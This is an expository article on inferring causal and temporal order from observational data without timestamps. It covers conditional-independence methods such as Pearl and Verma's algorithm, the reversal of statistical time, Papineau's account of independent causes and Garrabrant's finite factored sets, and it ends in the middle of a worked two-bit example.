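# Recovering temporal order from observational statistics

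## Time order, causal order and what a distribution contains

Recovering temporal order from observational statistics means working out which events came first, or which variables act on which others, from non-experimental data without timestamps. Philosophers, statisticians, computer scientists and physicists have all worked on versions of this problem. An epidemiologist with an undated table of patients' habits and illnesses faces one version, and a physicist trying to tell whether a film of jostling particles is running backwards faces another. Both work from an observational distribution, which consists of the joint probabilities of some variables as a passive observer records them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl says the wish to learn causes from raw data goes back to David Hume's time. He dates the first workable formal treatment to the mid-1980s, when researchers found the mathematical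 relations between graphs and probabilities.

The word "order" has three meanings here. Physical time is the order of events that clocks and records show. Causal order is the partial order in which every cause comes before its effects. It is partial because two variables with no causal path between them are not ordered relative to each other. Statistical time, a term from Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma, is an ordering that agrees with a minimal causal structure fitting the data. Analysts compute it from probabilities, and it may not match physical time.

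### Two tasks

Sometimes an observer knows the order of a sequence but not which end is the beginning. In a loose strip of film, for example, frame 17 lies between 16 and 18 in either direction, so the observer is missing only the answer to one yes-or-no question. In other cases the variables have no order, like the columns of a medical table, and the observer has to arrange them. The number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of variables. Kehrenberg (2022), in *Statistical Time or Timeless Causality*, counts 25 possible arrow diagrams without loops for three variables and 543 for four.

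The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a related distinction in *The Direction of Time*. As Glymour recounts in *As Time Goes By*, Reichenbach separated an "order of time", made up of relations of betweenness, from a "direction of time". Suppose an observer sees two balls together at one place and, at a single other moment, sees them at two different places. The laws of mechanics allow every motion to run in reverse, so the balls may both have been leaving the meeting place or both have been approaching it, but one cannot have been approaching while the other was leaving. The observer knows how the two paths run relative to each other, but not their overall direction. Someone with a shuffled table of variables does not have even the betweenness relations.

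### Probability, entropy and divergence

An invented survey of 1,000 people illustrates the definitions. X = 1 means that a person sleeps badly, and Y = 1 means that the person feels low. A fifth of the people sleep badly, so P(X=1) = 0.2. Of the bad sleepers, 90% feel low, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9, where the bar means "given that". Of the others, 10% feel low, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.1.

| | Y = 1 (feels low) | Y = 0 | Total |
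|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 (sleeps badly) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| X = 0 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells are the joint probabilities p(x,y), and they are all that a passive observer of these two variables can learn. A conditional probability is a joint probability divided by a total: p(y|x) = p(x,y)/p(x). Two variables are independent if p(x,y) = p(x)p(y) in every cell. Sleep and mood are not independent, because one cell is 0.18 while the product of its totals is 0.20 × 0.26 = 0.052. They would be conditionally independent given a third variable Z, such as workload, if sleep gave no further information about mood among people with the same workload.

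Shannon entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures a variable's average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, X has 0.72 and Y has 0.83. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), measures how far a distribution P departs from another distribution Q over the same outcomes. It is zero only when P and Q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value.

For the loose film strip, the natural use of the divergence is to compare a sequence with its own reversal. Suppose a wheel with three positions moves one place clockwise with probability 0.9 at each tick and one place counterclockwise with probability 0.1. The divergence between the forward and reversed statistics is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits per tick, so an observer who knows that such wheels tend to turn clockwise needs only a few ticks of film to orient it. If both moves had probability one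 half, the divergence would be zero and no length of film would reveal its direction. Physicists and statisticians call such a process time-reversible. Even when the divergence is large, an observer who doesn't know which way the wheel tends to turn can learn only that the two readings differ, not which one is true.

In the survey, the divergence between the actual table and the table expected under independence is 0.36 bits. This is the mutual information of X and Y, and it is symmetric, so knowing either how a person sleeps or their mood removes 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the other. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) illustrates this with a web shop that recommends a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases are equally informative about each other, but people buy the rucksack because they own the laptop, so the recommendation makes little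 sense. Mutual information does not capture this direction, which lies in the mechanism behind the purchases.

### The same table, written two ways

The survey results were given in the form p(x)p(y|x), with how people sleep first and then how mood depends on sleep, as if sleep came first. The same cells can be written as p(y)p(x|y), as if mood came first and sleep depended on it. In that form, P(Y=1) = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.18/0.26 = 0.69, and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.02/0.74 = 0.03. Multiplying out either form returns the same four numbers, so both assign the same probability to any possible sample, and even a survey of a billion people could not distinguish between them.

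Stating what the two stories disagree about requires the notion of an intervention, an action that sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the rest of the system's workings alone. *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* (Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues, 2019) defines X as a cause of Y if intervening on X changes the distribution of Y. A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows run from direct causes to effects. Each arrow has a mechanism, the rule or conditional distribution by which the cause produces its effect. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the causal Markov condition follows: given its direct causes, each variable is independent of all others except its direct and indirect effects.

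A third graph also fits the survey. Suppose that a heavy workload, Z, affects a fifth of the people, that exactly these people sleep badly, and that workload itself raises the chance of low mood from 0.1 to 0.9. The table of X and Y comes out unchanged. The graphs part ways once somebody acts:

| Causal graph | P(Y=1) after setting X to 1 | P(X=1) after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.90 | 0.20 |
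| Y → X | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| X ← Z → Y | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Waking people at night would make most of them miserable under the first graph but would not affect their mood under the other two. The survey provides no evidence about which would happen. Schölkopf notes that, in general, the three graphs can produce the same class of observational distributions, so observational data cannot distinguish them without additional assumptions.

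Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this problem extends beyond tiny examples. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem concerns three kinds of question: what we observe, what happens if we intervene, and what would have happened otherwise. For almost all structural causal models, in a measure-theoretic sense, information of one kind underdetermines the answers to questions of the next. More data or computing time does not resolve this underdetermination. Extra variables do help, because with three or more there can be informative patterns of conditional independence, such as the one produced by two causes of a single effect. Even so, inferring a causal arrow from such a pattern requires an assumption that the data do not supply. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat assumptions beyond those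 of associational analysis as part of what causal inference is.

### What has to be added

Every method for recovering order therefore requires an assumption, and the methods differ mainly in which one they use. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the causal structure rather than from numerical coincidence. Additive noise models assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause. Other methods assume that the distribution of the cause carries no information about the mechanism that produces the effect from the cause. Researchers formalize this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Physics uses the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a macrostate (a class of microscopic states that an observer does not distinguish) of very low entropy.

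None of these is a law of logic, and some fail in recognisable circumstances. Blöbaum and colleagues point out that a mechanism can become adjusted to its inputs, through deliberate design or long adaptation in nature, and then the two are no longer unrelated. They also plot national income against life expectancy for 194 countries, and the direction of influence is not visible in the plot. Their method infers from the same data that income is the cause by comparing the prediction errors in the two directions, but the inference depends on a postulate of unrelatedness that they call "not obvious at all".

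### How causal order and time order come apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Results Concerning Statistical Distinguishability* includes a theorem that the probabilities fix the causal graph uniquely if the analyst knows the time order of the variables and four other assumptions hold. Only earlier variables can cause later ones, every combination of values has positive probability, the graph satisfies the causal Markov condition, and no arrow can be removed without violating that condition. If the survey had recorded sleep (X) on Monday and mood (Y) on Tuesday, the time order would rule out Y → X. The Markov condition excludes a hidden common cause such as workload, so only X → Y would remain.

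A causal graph is defined by variables, arrows and the absence of cycles, without reference to time. An arrow means that one variable responds to intervention on another, regardless of when either occurs. Time was left out deliberately, because many variables, such as a student's motivation, have no clear date, and many models describe an equilibrium whose equations all hold at once. Weinberger (2019) discusses the method of causal ordering that Herbert Simon designed for simultaneous equations. If one equation determines X by itself and another determines Y from X, then X comes before Y in the causal order because X can be solved for without Y but not the reverse, even though both equations hold at the same moment.

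*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) argues that causal directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) should always specify the times their variables refer to. In the graph aspirin → headache, the missing arrow from headache to aspirin could mean that headaches have no effect on later aspirin-taking, which is false, since people take aspirin because their heads hurt. Or it could mean only that the graph concerns aspirin taken before the headache, which leaves open whether the headache affects later aspirin-taking. Adding times removes the ambiguity, because aspirin at noon affects the headache at one, which affects aspirin at two. If the two doses are merged into one variable, a cycle appears. The paper shows that a cycle between two variables is possible only if at least one of them covers several points in time.

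Pearl replies, in a passage they quote, that relying on temporal information rules out in advance the cases where temporal order is not well defined. His approach has an advantage for recovering temporal order, because a method that needs dates as input cannot be used to recover them. But the objection still limits what a method without dates can deliver. An arrow from "smoking", a variable that sums up years of behaviour, to "lung cancer" does not by itself show that any particular cigarette came before any particular tumour.

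Statistical time can even run opposite to physical time. In *Reversing Statistical Time*, Markus (2000) asked Pearl for the general recipe behind an example of this. Pearl answered with two quantities, X(t) and Y(t), each depending on the previous values of both and on its own random shock. The present X and Y are uncorrelated given the previous pair, because only the unrelated shocks still vary, but they are correlated given the next pair, so statistical time agrees with physical time. If the same process is described by two mixtures of X and Y, each new shock combines both old ones, so the new shocks are generally correlated and the agreement is lost. Pearl's recipe is to choose mixtures whose prediction errors are uncorrelated when the past is predicted from the future, which makes statistical time run backwards.

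A small example shows that the reversal can be complete. Let X(t) be an independent, normally distributed random number with variance 1 at each step, and let Y(t) be half the sum of X(t−1) and Y(t−1), plus a normal shock with variance ½. The covariance of X and Y is 0 given the previous pair and −¼ given the next pair. These two values are swapped for V = (Y − X)/√2 and U = (Y + X)/√2, which contain the same information as X and Y. V and U read backwards have the same statistics as X and Y read forwards, so no test on the numbers alone could distinguish a forward recording of one pair from a backward recording of the other.

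The direction an analyst finds therefore depends partly on the choice of variables. Pearl's Temporal Bias Conjecture is that in most natural phenomena, physical time coincides with at least one statistical time, and he has suggested that human language may have settled on variables that make this true. *Why do Minimal Bayes Nets often correspond to Causal Models of Reality*, an online forum post, finds this unsatisfying and asks why arrows derived from economy of description should have anything to do with mechanisms that respond to interventions. Evidence on the conjecture is thin. Pearl's former student Alex Balke tested it on economic time series, but the results were inconclusive because he lacked adequate data.

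## Order from conditional independence

### Forks and colliders

A third variable can supply the direction that a table of two variables lacks. Reichenbach worked towards this idea with what he called a conjunctive fork. For example, storms in a town might make trains run late and basements flood. Over a year, late trains and flooded basements go together, but the two are independent among stormy days and among calm days. The storm, their common cause, is said to screen off one from the other.

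Holding a common effect fixed does the opposite, generally making its independent causes dependent. Suppose that a fifth of people have a cold and a fifth have hay fever, independently, and that 90% of people with either condition sneeze, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among people who sneeze, 69% of those without hay fever have a cold, but only 20% of those with hay fever do, because the hay fever already accounts for the sneezing. A variable with two arrows running into it, like sneezing here, is called a collider.

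Reichenbach thought that a common effect usually satisfies the same conditions as a common cause, so he looked for the direction of time elsewhere. In his definition, C is earlier than A and B if C screens them off and no event on the other side of the fork also does. Glymour shows, however, that if two independent causes and their common effect each have two possible values, the causes cannot stay independent given the effect. Suppose A and B were independent both when their common effect C happens and when it does not. The probability of B given A would then be an average of P(B | C) and P(B | not C), weighted by the probabilities of C and not C given A. If C is related to both A and B, this average differs from P(B), so A and B were not independent to begin with. Reichenbach's definition also committed him to the view that two events jointly produce a third only if they have a common cause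 themselves, which Glymour considers useless for practical inference. Glymour concludes that the statistics of common effects, not of common causes, can fix a causal order.

### Graphs that the data cannot separate

The chain A → B → C factors the joint probability as p(a)p(b|a)p(c|b). Since p(a)p(b|a) equals p(b)p(a|b), this product equals p(b)p(a|b)p(c|b), the factorization for the fork A ← B → C. Replacing p(b)p(c|b) with p(c)p(b|c) then gives p(c)p(b|c)p(a|b), the factorization for the reversed chain A ← B ← C. All three graphs imply that A and C are independent given B, and they imply no other independence. They are therefore Markov equivalent, and no amount of observational data can separate them by conditional independence. The collider A → B ← C differs from them because its factorization, p(a)p(c)p(b|a,c), makes A and C independent until the analyst conditions on B.

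*The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time*, an online forum post, cites the general theorem that two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked. The 25 possible graphs of three variables fall into 11 classes by this rule. Three classes contain a single collider graph each, and the independences determine the direction of every arrow in those graphs. In seven other classes they determine the direction of no arrow, and the last class contains only the graph without arrows.

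Adding variables can reveal a causal direction that a smaller set leaves undetermined. In *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, Papineau (2022) imagines that private schooling and good examination results are correlated only because both depend on parental income. The correlations among these three variables are equally compatible with schooling affecting income and income affecting results. But if a fourth variable is correlated only with schooling and a fifth only with results, then schooling and results are both colliders, and the arrows must run from income to each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a theorem that any two equivalent graphs become distinguishable within some larger set of variables. Whether the extra variables exist in a given case is an empirical matter, as Papineau acknowledges.

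### The inductive causation algorithm

Researchers did not turn these facts into a procedure until the late 1980s. In *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, a chapter of his book *Causality*, Pearl (2013) describes starting with tree-shaped graphs in 1987 with George Rebane, then extending the work to general graphs with Verma between 1988 and 1992. A team at Carnegie Mellon University developed an almost identical algorithm. A group at Stanford took a Bayesian approach, using data to update the prior probabilities of whole candidate graphs.

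Pearl and Verma's inductive causation algorithm takes a distribution's independences as input and returns a graph with as many arrows as can be justified from them. One example has four variables, which are having a cold (a), having hay fever (b), sneezing (c) and wiping one's nose (d). In the data, a is independent of b, and d is independent of a and b together given c. Any other independences follow from these two. The algorithm does not use dates or the meanings of the letters.

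For every pair of variables, the algorithm first searches for a set of other variables that makes the pair independent when conditioned on. It links the pair only if no such set exists. Here a and b are independent without conditioning on anything, so their separating set is empty. Conditioning on c separates both a and b from d. The remaining links are a–c, b–c and c–d, none of which has a direction yet.

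The algorithm next looks for colliders. If two unlinked variables share a neighbour that is not in their separating set, the neighbour must be a collider, because a common cause or an intermediate step would have left the pair dependent. For example, a and b share the neighbour c and their separating set is empty, so the arrows run a → c ← b. The pair a and d also share the neighbour c, but c is in their separating set, so it is not a collider on the path between them.

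Finally, if pointing a remaining link one way would create a new collider or a cycle, the algorithm points it the other way. An arrow from d to c would make c a collider between a and d, and colds would then be independent of nose-wiping. But if 80% of sneezers and 10% of other people wipe their noses, then 73% of people with colds do so, compared with 28% of people without, so the last arrow must run c → d. Colds and hay fever therefore come before sneezing, which comes before nose-wiping, but the algorithm does not order colds and hay fever relative to each other. In larger graphs, directing one link can determine the direction of others. Verma, Pearl and later Christopher Meek showed that four rules of this type find every direction that can be inferred from the independences.

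The number of tests grows quickly if the search tries every possible separating set for every pair of variables. Four variables require at most 24 tests, but 20 variables have 190 pairs with 262,144 possible separating sets each, or about 50 million tests. The PC algorithm, the Carnegie Mellon version of the search, starts with small separating sets and drops links as it goes, which makes sparse graphs manageable.

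### Minimality and faithfulness

A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can reproduce any distribution, and for four variables there is one such graph for each of the 24 possible orderings. Without a preference for simpler graphs, the data would not determine the direction of any arrow. Pearl and Verma's minimality condition discards a graph if another graph fits the data and can generate only some of the distributions that the first can. In the sneezing example, it rules out an extra arrow from colds to nose-wiping, which would fit the data only if its strength happened to be zero.

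Minimality alone is not enough. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) retells Pearl's example of a bell that rings whenever two fair coins land the same way up. Any two of the three variables are independent, but any two together determine the third. The bell could be the joint effect of the coins, or either coin could be the joint effect of the bell and the other coin. All three graphs are minimal, but they imply different temporal orders. All three also violate faithfulness, because each contains arrows between variables that are independent in the data. If both coins are bent so that they land heads 60% of the time, the bell rings with probability 0.6 after the first coin lands heads and 0.4 after it lands tails. The two coins are then the only independent pair, so of the three graphs, only the correct one fits the data.

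A more worrying failure occurs in an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. In a linear model, let the direct effect be 0.2, the effect of pills on pregnancy −0.5 and the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis 0.4. The indirect effect is −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the two paths cancel and pills and thrombosis are uncorrelated. The algorithm would find that pills and thrombosis are independent, that both are correlated with pregnancy, and that pregnancy is not in the separating set. It would then infer that thrombosis causes pregnancy, which reverses the real order.

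Exact cancellation is improbable. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, notes that the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero in linear models with normally distributed noise and in models with discrete variables. But detecting a correlation of 0.01 at the usual 5% level takes roughly 40,000 observations, so an analyst with 1,000 would probably treat a near-cancellation as an independence. Papineau accepts that approximate failures of faithfulness are common enough to mislead researchers.

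### Hidden common causes

The argument so far assumes that every common cause of the recorded variables is itself recorded. Papineau shows how easily this can fail. Suppose that anxiety and body weight are uncorrelated and that both are correlated with high blood pressure. The algorithm infers that anxiety raises blood pressure. But if social class, unrecorded, affects both anxiety and blood pressure, the same independences would hold even if anxiety had no effect on blood pressure.

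Some conclusions hold even if there are hidden variables. In the sneezing example, suppose that sneezing has no effect on nose-wiping and that an unrecorded irritant causes both. Sneezing would then be a collider between colds and the irritant. Among people who sneeze, those without a cold would be more likely to have been exposed to the irritant, and so more likely to wipe their noses. But in the data, colds and nose-wiping are independent given sneezing, so the arrow from sneezing to nose-wiping must stay.

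The arrow from colds to sneezing may not be a genuine causal link, because a hidden cause of both would produce the same independences. The independences show only that sneezing does not cause colds. Pearl and Verma extended their algorithm to mark which arrows are genuine causal links and which could come from a hidden common cause. At Carnegie Mellon, Spirtes and his colleagues developed a counterpart, the FCI algorithm. Both algorithms need at least one earlier variable, such as the cold, to establish a later link as causal, so neither can do so from two correlated variables alone.

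### Statistical time

A distribution may have many statistical times, because several minimal causal structures may fit it. If each of 100 readings of a quantity depends only on the reading before it, the series is a chain without colliders, and the arrows can run outwards from any of the readings. Starting from the first reading matches physical time, starting from the last reverses it, and starting from any of the other 98 makes time run in both directions from that reading.

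Two interacting quantities are much more informative. Kehrenberg illustrates this with an earthquake and a burglar, either of which might break a back window or set off the dog in the front yard. The earthquake and the burglary are independent, and the window and the dog are independent given both. Each possible cause is linked to each effect, and the algorithm finds colliders at the window and the dog, so all four arrows run from the causes to the effects.

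The same pattern repeats along Pearl's pair of coupled Markov chains, whose equations are:

X(t) = αX(t−1) + βY(t−1) + ξ(t)

Y(t) = γX(t−1) + δY(t−1) + η(t)

The shocks ξ and η are independent of each other and of everything earlier. Suppose somebody shuffles the readings and removes the dates. Any two simultaneous readings are independent given the pair before them. Because this conditioning set excludes the pair after them, the later readings are colliders. The algorithm can direct every link except some at the first pair. To estimate the independences, the analyst needs readings from many runs of the process or from long stretches of one run.

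The Temporal Bias Conjecture extends this from a model to the world, but it requires agreement with only one statistical time. This is a modest claim, since even the single chain satisfies it. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* goes further and proposes the recovered partial order as a definition of time. Pearl did not propose this definition, and his treatment of the coupled chains shows what is wrong with it.

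### A change of variables

Pearl's method of mixing X and Y to make statistical time run backwards follows from a short calculation. Let Z(t) be the vector (X(t), Y(t)). The two equations become Z(t) = MZ(t−1) + N(t), where the matrix M contains the four coefficients and N(t) contains the two shocks. The shocks are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix Q is diagonal.

Once the process has settled, the covariance matrix S of the pair is the same at every step, and S = MSMᵀ + Q. To run the process backwards, an analyst estimates the earlier pair from the later one. The best linear estimate is SMᵀS⁻¹Z(t), and its errors have covariance matrix R = S − SMᵀS⁻¹MS. In general R is not diagonal, which is why the analyst can infer the direction from X and Y.

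If we describe the same process with new variables W = TZ, where T is an invertible matrix, the forward errors have covariance TQTᵀ and the backward errors have covariance TRTᵀ. Some rotation T always makes the backward matrix diagonal, and it usually makes the forward matrix non-diagonal. In the earlier numerical example, Q has 1 and ½ on its diagonal, and R has ¾ on its diagonal and −¼ off it. A rotation by 45 degrees makes R diagonal and produces the reversed pair, V and U.

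A third possibility is to make both matrices diagonal, which a single change of variables can always do. In this example, the new variables are X + 0.56Y and X − 3.56Y. Someone who recorded those two quantities would find uncorrelated errors in both directions and have no reason to prefer either. If statistical time defined time, the direction of the same process would depend on which pair of variables someone recorded.

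The calculation uses only correlations. For normally distributed shocks, uncorrelated means independent, so the backward errors are fully independent. With other distributions, Pearl's recipe removes the correlation between the backward errors but may leave them dependent in other ways, so a test that detects such dependence might still find the true direction.

In his reply to Markus, Pearl suggests that X and Y could be the positions of two particles, temperature and pressure, or sales and advertising spending. Nothing in the mathematics favours the particles' positions over, say, their midpoint and the distance between them. He therefore attributes the usual agreement of physical and statistical time to the terms people choose, not to physics. He and Verma speculated that evolution favoured variables with unrelated forward shocks because they make the future easier to predict, and predicting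 the future helped our ancestors survive more than explaining the past did.

### How much depends on the right variables

Spirtes argues that an unsuitable choice of variables can also make the causal Markov condition fail. Two particles have independent random positions P₁ and P₂ and never influence each other. Let C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. C and D contain exactly the same information as the positions, but their correlation is 0.8. Neither causes the other, and Spirtes argues that the positions are not hidden common causes either, because C and D redescribe them at the same moment. The condition therefore fails for C and D, although it holds for P₁ and P₂.

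The consequences are worse if one of the original variables affects the other. Spirtes takes a system in which A affects B and mixes the variables in the same way. In the new description, each variable depends on the other, forming a cycle, and their noise terms are correlated. When Spirtes wrote, there were reliable algorithms for graphs with hidden common causes and others for graphs with cycles, but he knew of none that handled both.

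One answer is that the positions are real properties and C and D are not. Spirtes considers a physical version of this argument. Changing C while leaving D alone would require adjusting both particles at once in a coordinated way, and if they are far apart, no signal could travel fast enough to arrange it. This is a reason to prefer the positions in the particle case, but it does not extend to gross domestic product and inflation, or to a person's intelligence and personality, which are not in separate places. A poor choice of variable can make even an experiment's result ambiguous. Researchers measured total cholesterol as a cause of heart attacks until they found that it is the sum of one type that causes them and another that prevents them. The effect of an experiment that lowers total cholesterol therefore depends on which type it lowers.

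### Papineau's independent causes

Papineau gives a physical explanation of why causal inference works. In his account, X causes Y if X is an ancestor of Y in a set of lawlike equations, each of which makes a variable depend on earlier ones in the list and on its own noise term, with all the noise terms independent. This independence constrains the order of the variables. If schooling depends on parental income as S = aP + e, with e independent of P, rearranging gives P = S/a − e/a. The leftover term −e/a is not independent of S, because S contains e, so income comes before schooling. Faithfulness follows as a reliable rule of thumb, and Hesslow's pills are not a counterexample, because both paths exist in the equations even when their effects cancel in the data.

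Papineau recognises that this doesn't always settle the order. If income and schooling are jointly normal, a regression of income on schooling also has an independent error term. His 2022 paper therefore adds that the equations must be expandable, meaning that when further correlated variables are added, a larger system with independent error terms must still contain the original equations.

This addition achieves less than Papineau hopes. The table from the survey of sleep and mood can be produced in either order. In one, each person gets a random number between 0 and 1, and feels low if it is below 0.9 for bad sleepers or below 0.1 for others. In the other, each person gets a different random number, and sleeps badly if it is below 0.69 for those who feel low or below 0.03 for others. In both cases the random number is independent of the supposed cause. The same construction works for any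 number of variables in any order, and a new variable can always be placed last, so adding variables never excludes an ordering by itself. Papineau's argument that only the causal ordering survives relies on the larger system being faithful, and so on the rule of thumb that his account was meant to explain.

Papineau reasonably answers that noise terms must stand for real influences and equations for real laws, which rules out random numbers invented to fit a table. In his 2025 paper, he rejects unwanted systems on such grounds and suggests that genuine macroscopic quantities are those that show lawlike behaviour of their own. But V and U pass that test, because read backwards they obey equations just as simple as those for X and Y read forwards. Papineau also says his thesis requires only that some way of grouping an effect's causes, not every way, makes them independent. By that standard,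 the backward reading of V and U would also qualify as causal.

Papineau's argument from physics is stronger. He traces the independence of noise terms to quantum events, in which a particle without a definite state acquires one by interacting with a larger system. The definite outcome always comes after the indefinite state, and outcomes in unrelated places are normally unrelated. The exceptions are carefully prepared laboratory experiments on entangled particles, whose results stay correlated even given everything about their common source. If two particles are each jostled by their own surroundings, the forward shocks to their positions are independent, but the shocks to their midpoint and separation are correlated unless both particles are jostled equally hard. For positions, then, statistical and physical time agree because of a fact about the world, and Pearl was wrong to attribute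 the agreement entirely to language.

This explanation leaves two things unexplained. The first is why the noise terms are independent. Papineau compares them to the independent microscopic initial conditions of statistical mechanics, and physicists usually appeal to the Past Hypothesis to explain why such independence holds at the start of a process and not at its end. The second is the choice of variables. Separate surroundings are a reason to choose the positions of particles, but that fact about location is not in the observational distribution, and it does not help with variables such as inflation or personality. For these, Papineau's account turns an objection about the choice of words into one about the choice of real quantities, but does not answer it. Scott Garrabrant's factored sets approach instead orders every variable that can be defined on the possible outcomes, not just those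 on a list chosen in advance.

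## Order from the information content of variables

### Every question is a variable

Pearl and Verma's algorithm takes a list of variables as input and orders them. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that such a list already contains information about the world that did not come from the statistics. Garrabrant instead starts from a finite set of possible outcomes, with a probability for each, and counts every question about the outcome as a variable.

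A variable in this framework is a partition, which divides the outcomes into non-overlapping parts, one for each value of the variable. Suppose somebody sends a bit X over a noisy line and a bit Y arrives at the other end. The four possible outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with X written first. The variable X divides them into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. Whether the line flipped the bit is also a variable, Z = X xor Y, which is 0 if X and Y match and 1 if they differ. It divides the outcomes into {00, 11} and {01, 10}. Four outcomes have 15 partitions, ranging from a single part containing all of them, which is a constant, to four parts with one outcome each.

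Pearl and Verma's algorithm fails on a list like this because some of the variables determine others. Suppose it receives X, Y, Z and the pair (X, Y) as four variables. Given the pair, the other three are constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so the algorithm removes the links between X, Y and Z. Any two of X, Y and Z determine the pair, so the algorithm also removes the links between the pair and each of them. The resulting graph has no arrows, which wrongly implies that all four variables are independent.

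### Factorizations and histories

Garrabrant replaces the causal graph with a factorization, which works like a system of coordinates. A factorization is a set of variables, called factors, each with more than one possible answer, such that choosing one answer for each factor picks out exactly one outcome. The four outcomes of the noisy line have four factorizations: the pairs {X, Y}, {X, Z} and {Y, Z}, and a trivial one whose only factor is the partition into single outcomes. A set with a prime number of outcomes has only the trivial factorization, but a set of eight has 1,681 and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

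The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If the factors are X and Z, the history of X is {X} and the history of Z is {Z}. The history of Y is {X, Z}, because the received bit depends on both the original bit and the flip. The constant variable has an empty history, and the other eleven variables have the same history as Y.

Each variable has a unique smallest set of factors that determines it. Suppose that factors 1 and 2 determine a variable, and so do factors 2 and 3. Changing factor 3 does not change the variable, because factors 1 and 2 determine it. Changing factor 1 does not change it either, because factors 2 and 3 determine it. Factor 2 therefore determines the variable by itself. This argument works only because every combination of factor values is possible.

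Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history also has additional factors. In the noisy line, X and Z are orthogonal, and both are strictly before Y. Garrabrant shows that the order can be defined from orthogonality alone, since one variable is before another exactly when every variable orthogonal to the second is also orthogonal to the first.

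Conway's Game of Life illustrates this order in a larger system. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells of the starting grid, a cell's history is a block of nine starting cells after one step and a block of 25 after two. A cell at step one is strictly before the same cell at step two, because the larger block contains the smaller. Two cells at step one are orthogonal if their blocks do not overlap. These histories resemble the past light cones of relativity, the regions of spacetime from which a signal could have reached an event.

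This order depends on using the starting cells as factors. Some other grid games have reversible rules, so the final grid determines the starting one. In those games, the final cells are also a factorization of the set of possible runs, and using them as factors would put late cells before early ones. Only the probabilities can justify preferring one factorization to another.

### The fundamental theorem

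A probability distribution fits a factored set if its factors are independent, so that each outcome's probability is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. Suppose that X is 1 with probability 0.3 and that the line flips a bit with probability 0.2, whichever bit it is:

| X | Y | Z = X xor Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
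| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

The factorization {X, Z} fits this table by construction. The factorization {X, Y} does not, because it would require P(X=0) × P(Y=0) = 0.7 × 0.62 = 0.434 in a cell where the table has 0.56. The factorization {Y, Z} also fails, because it would require 0.62 × 0.8 = 0.496 in the same cell.

Learning something about the outcome can make factors dependent on each other. If a 0 arrives, X and Z are either both 0 or both 1. The history of a variable given an event is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. The set must determine the variable within the event, and combining the values of the factors in the set from one outcome in the event with the values of the remaining factors from another must always give an outcome in the event. Given Y = 0, the set {X} fails the second condition, because combining X = 0 from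 one outcome with Z = 1 from the other gives Y = 1. X and Z therefore both have the history {X, Z} given Y = 0, so they are no longer orthogonal, and Y behaves like a collider in a causal graph.

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem concerns any three variables A, B and C on a finite factored set. A and B are orthogonal given C if and only if they are conditionally independent given C in every distribution that fits the factored set. In symbols, for all values of the three variables and all such distributions,

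P(a,c) P(b,c) = P(a,b,c) P(c).

The proof treats probabilities as polynomials. An outcome's probability is a product with one term for each factor, so an event's probability is a sum of such products. If the equation holds for every choice of factor probabilities, the polynomials on its two sides must be identical. Since polynomials factor uniquely, this can happen only if the histories of A and B given C do not overlap.

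Orthogonal variables must be independent in every distribution. Let p be the probability that X = 1 and q the probability of a flip. Then P(X=1, Y=1) − P(X=1)P(Y=1) equals p(1−p)(1−2q), which is 0.126 in the table above. X and Y are not orthogonal, because this expression is usually not zero. But it is zero if q = ½, since a line that flips half of all bits transmits no information. Someone who saw only that distribution might take X and Y to be orthogonal, so inferring orthogonality from data requires an assumption analogous to faithfulness.

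### The order of two bits

Suppose an analyst has the table but does not know which bit came first. X and Y are dependent, so a causal graph on these two variables could have an arrow either way or a hidden common cause. But the analyst can also check whether each bit is independent of X xor Y. The bits differ with probability 0.2 whether X is 0 or 1, so X is independent of X xor Y. They differ with probability 0.14/0.38 = 0.37 when Y = 1 and 0.06/0.62 = 0.10 when Y = 0, so Y is not independent of X xor Y.

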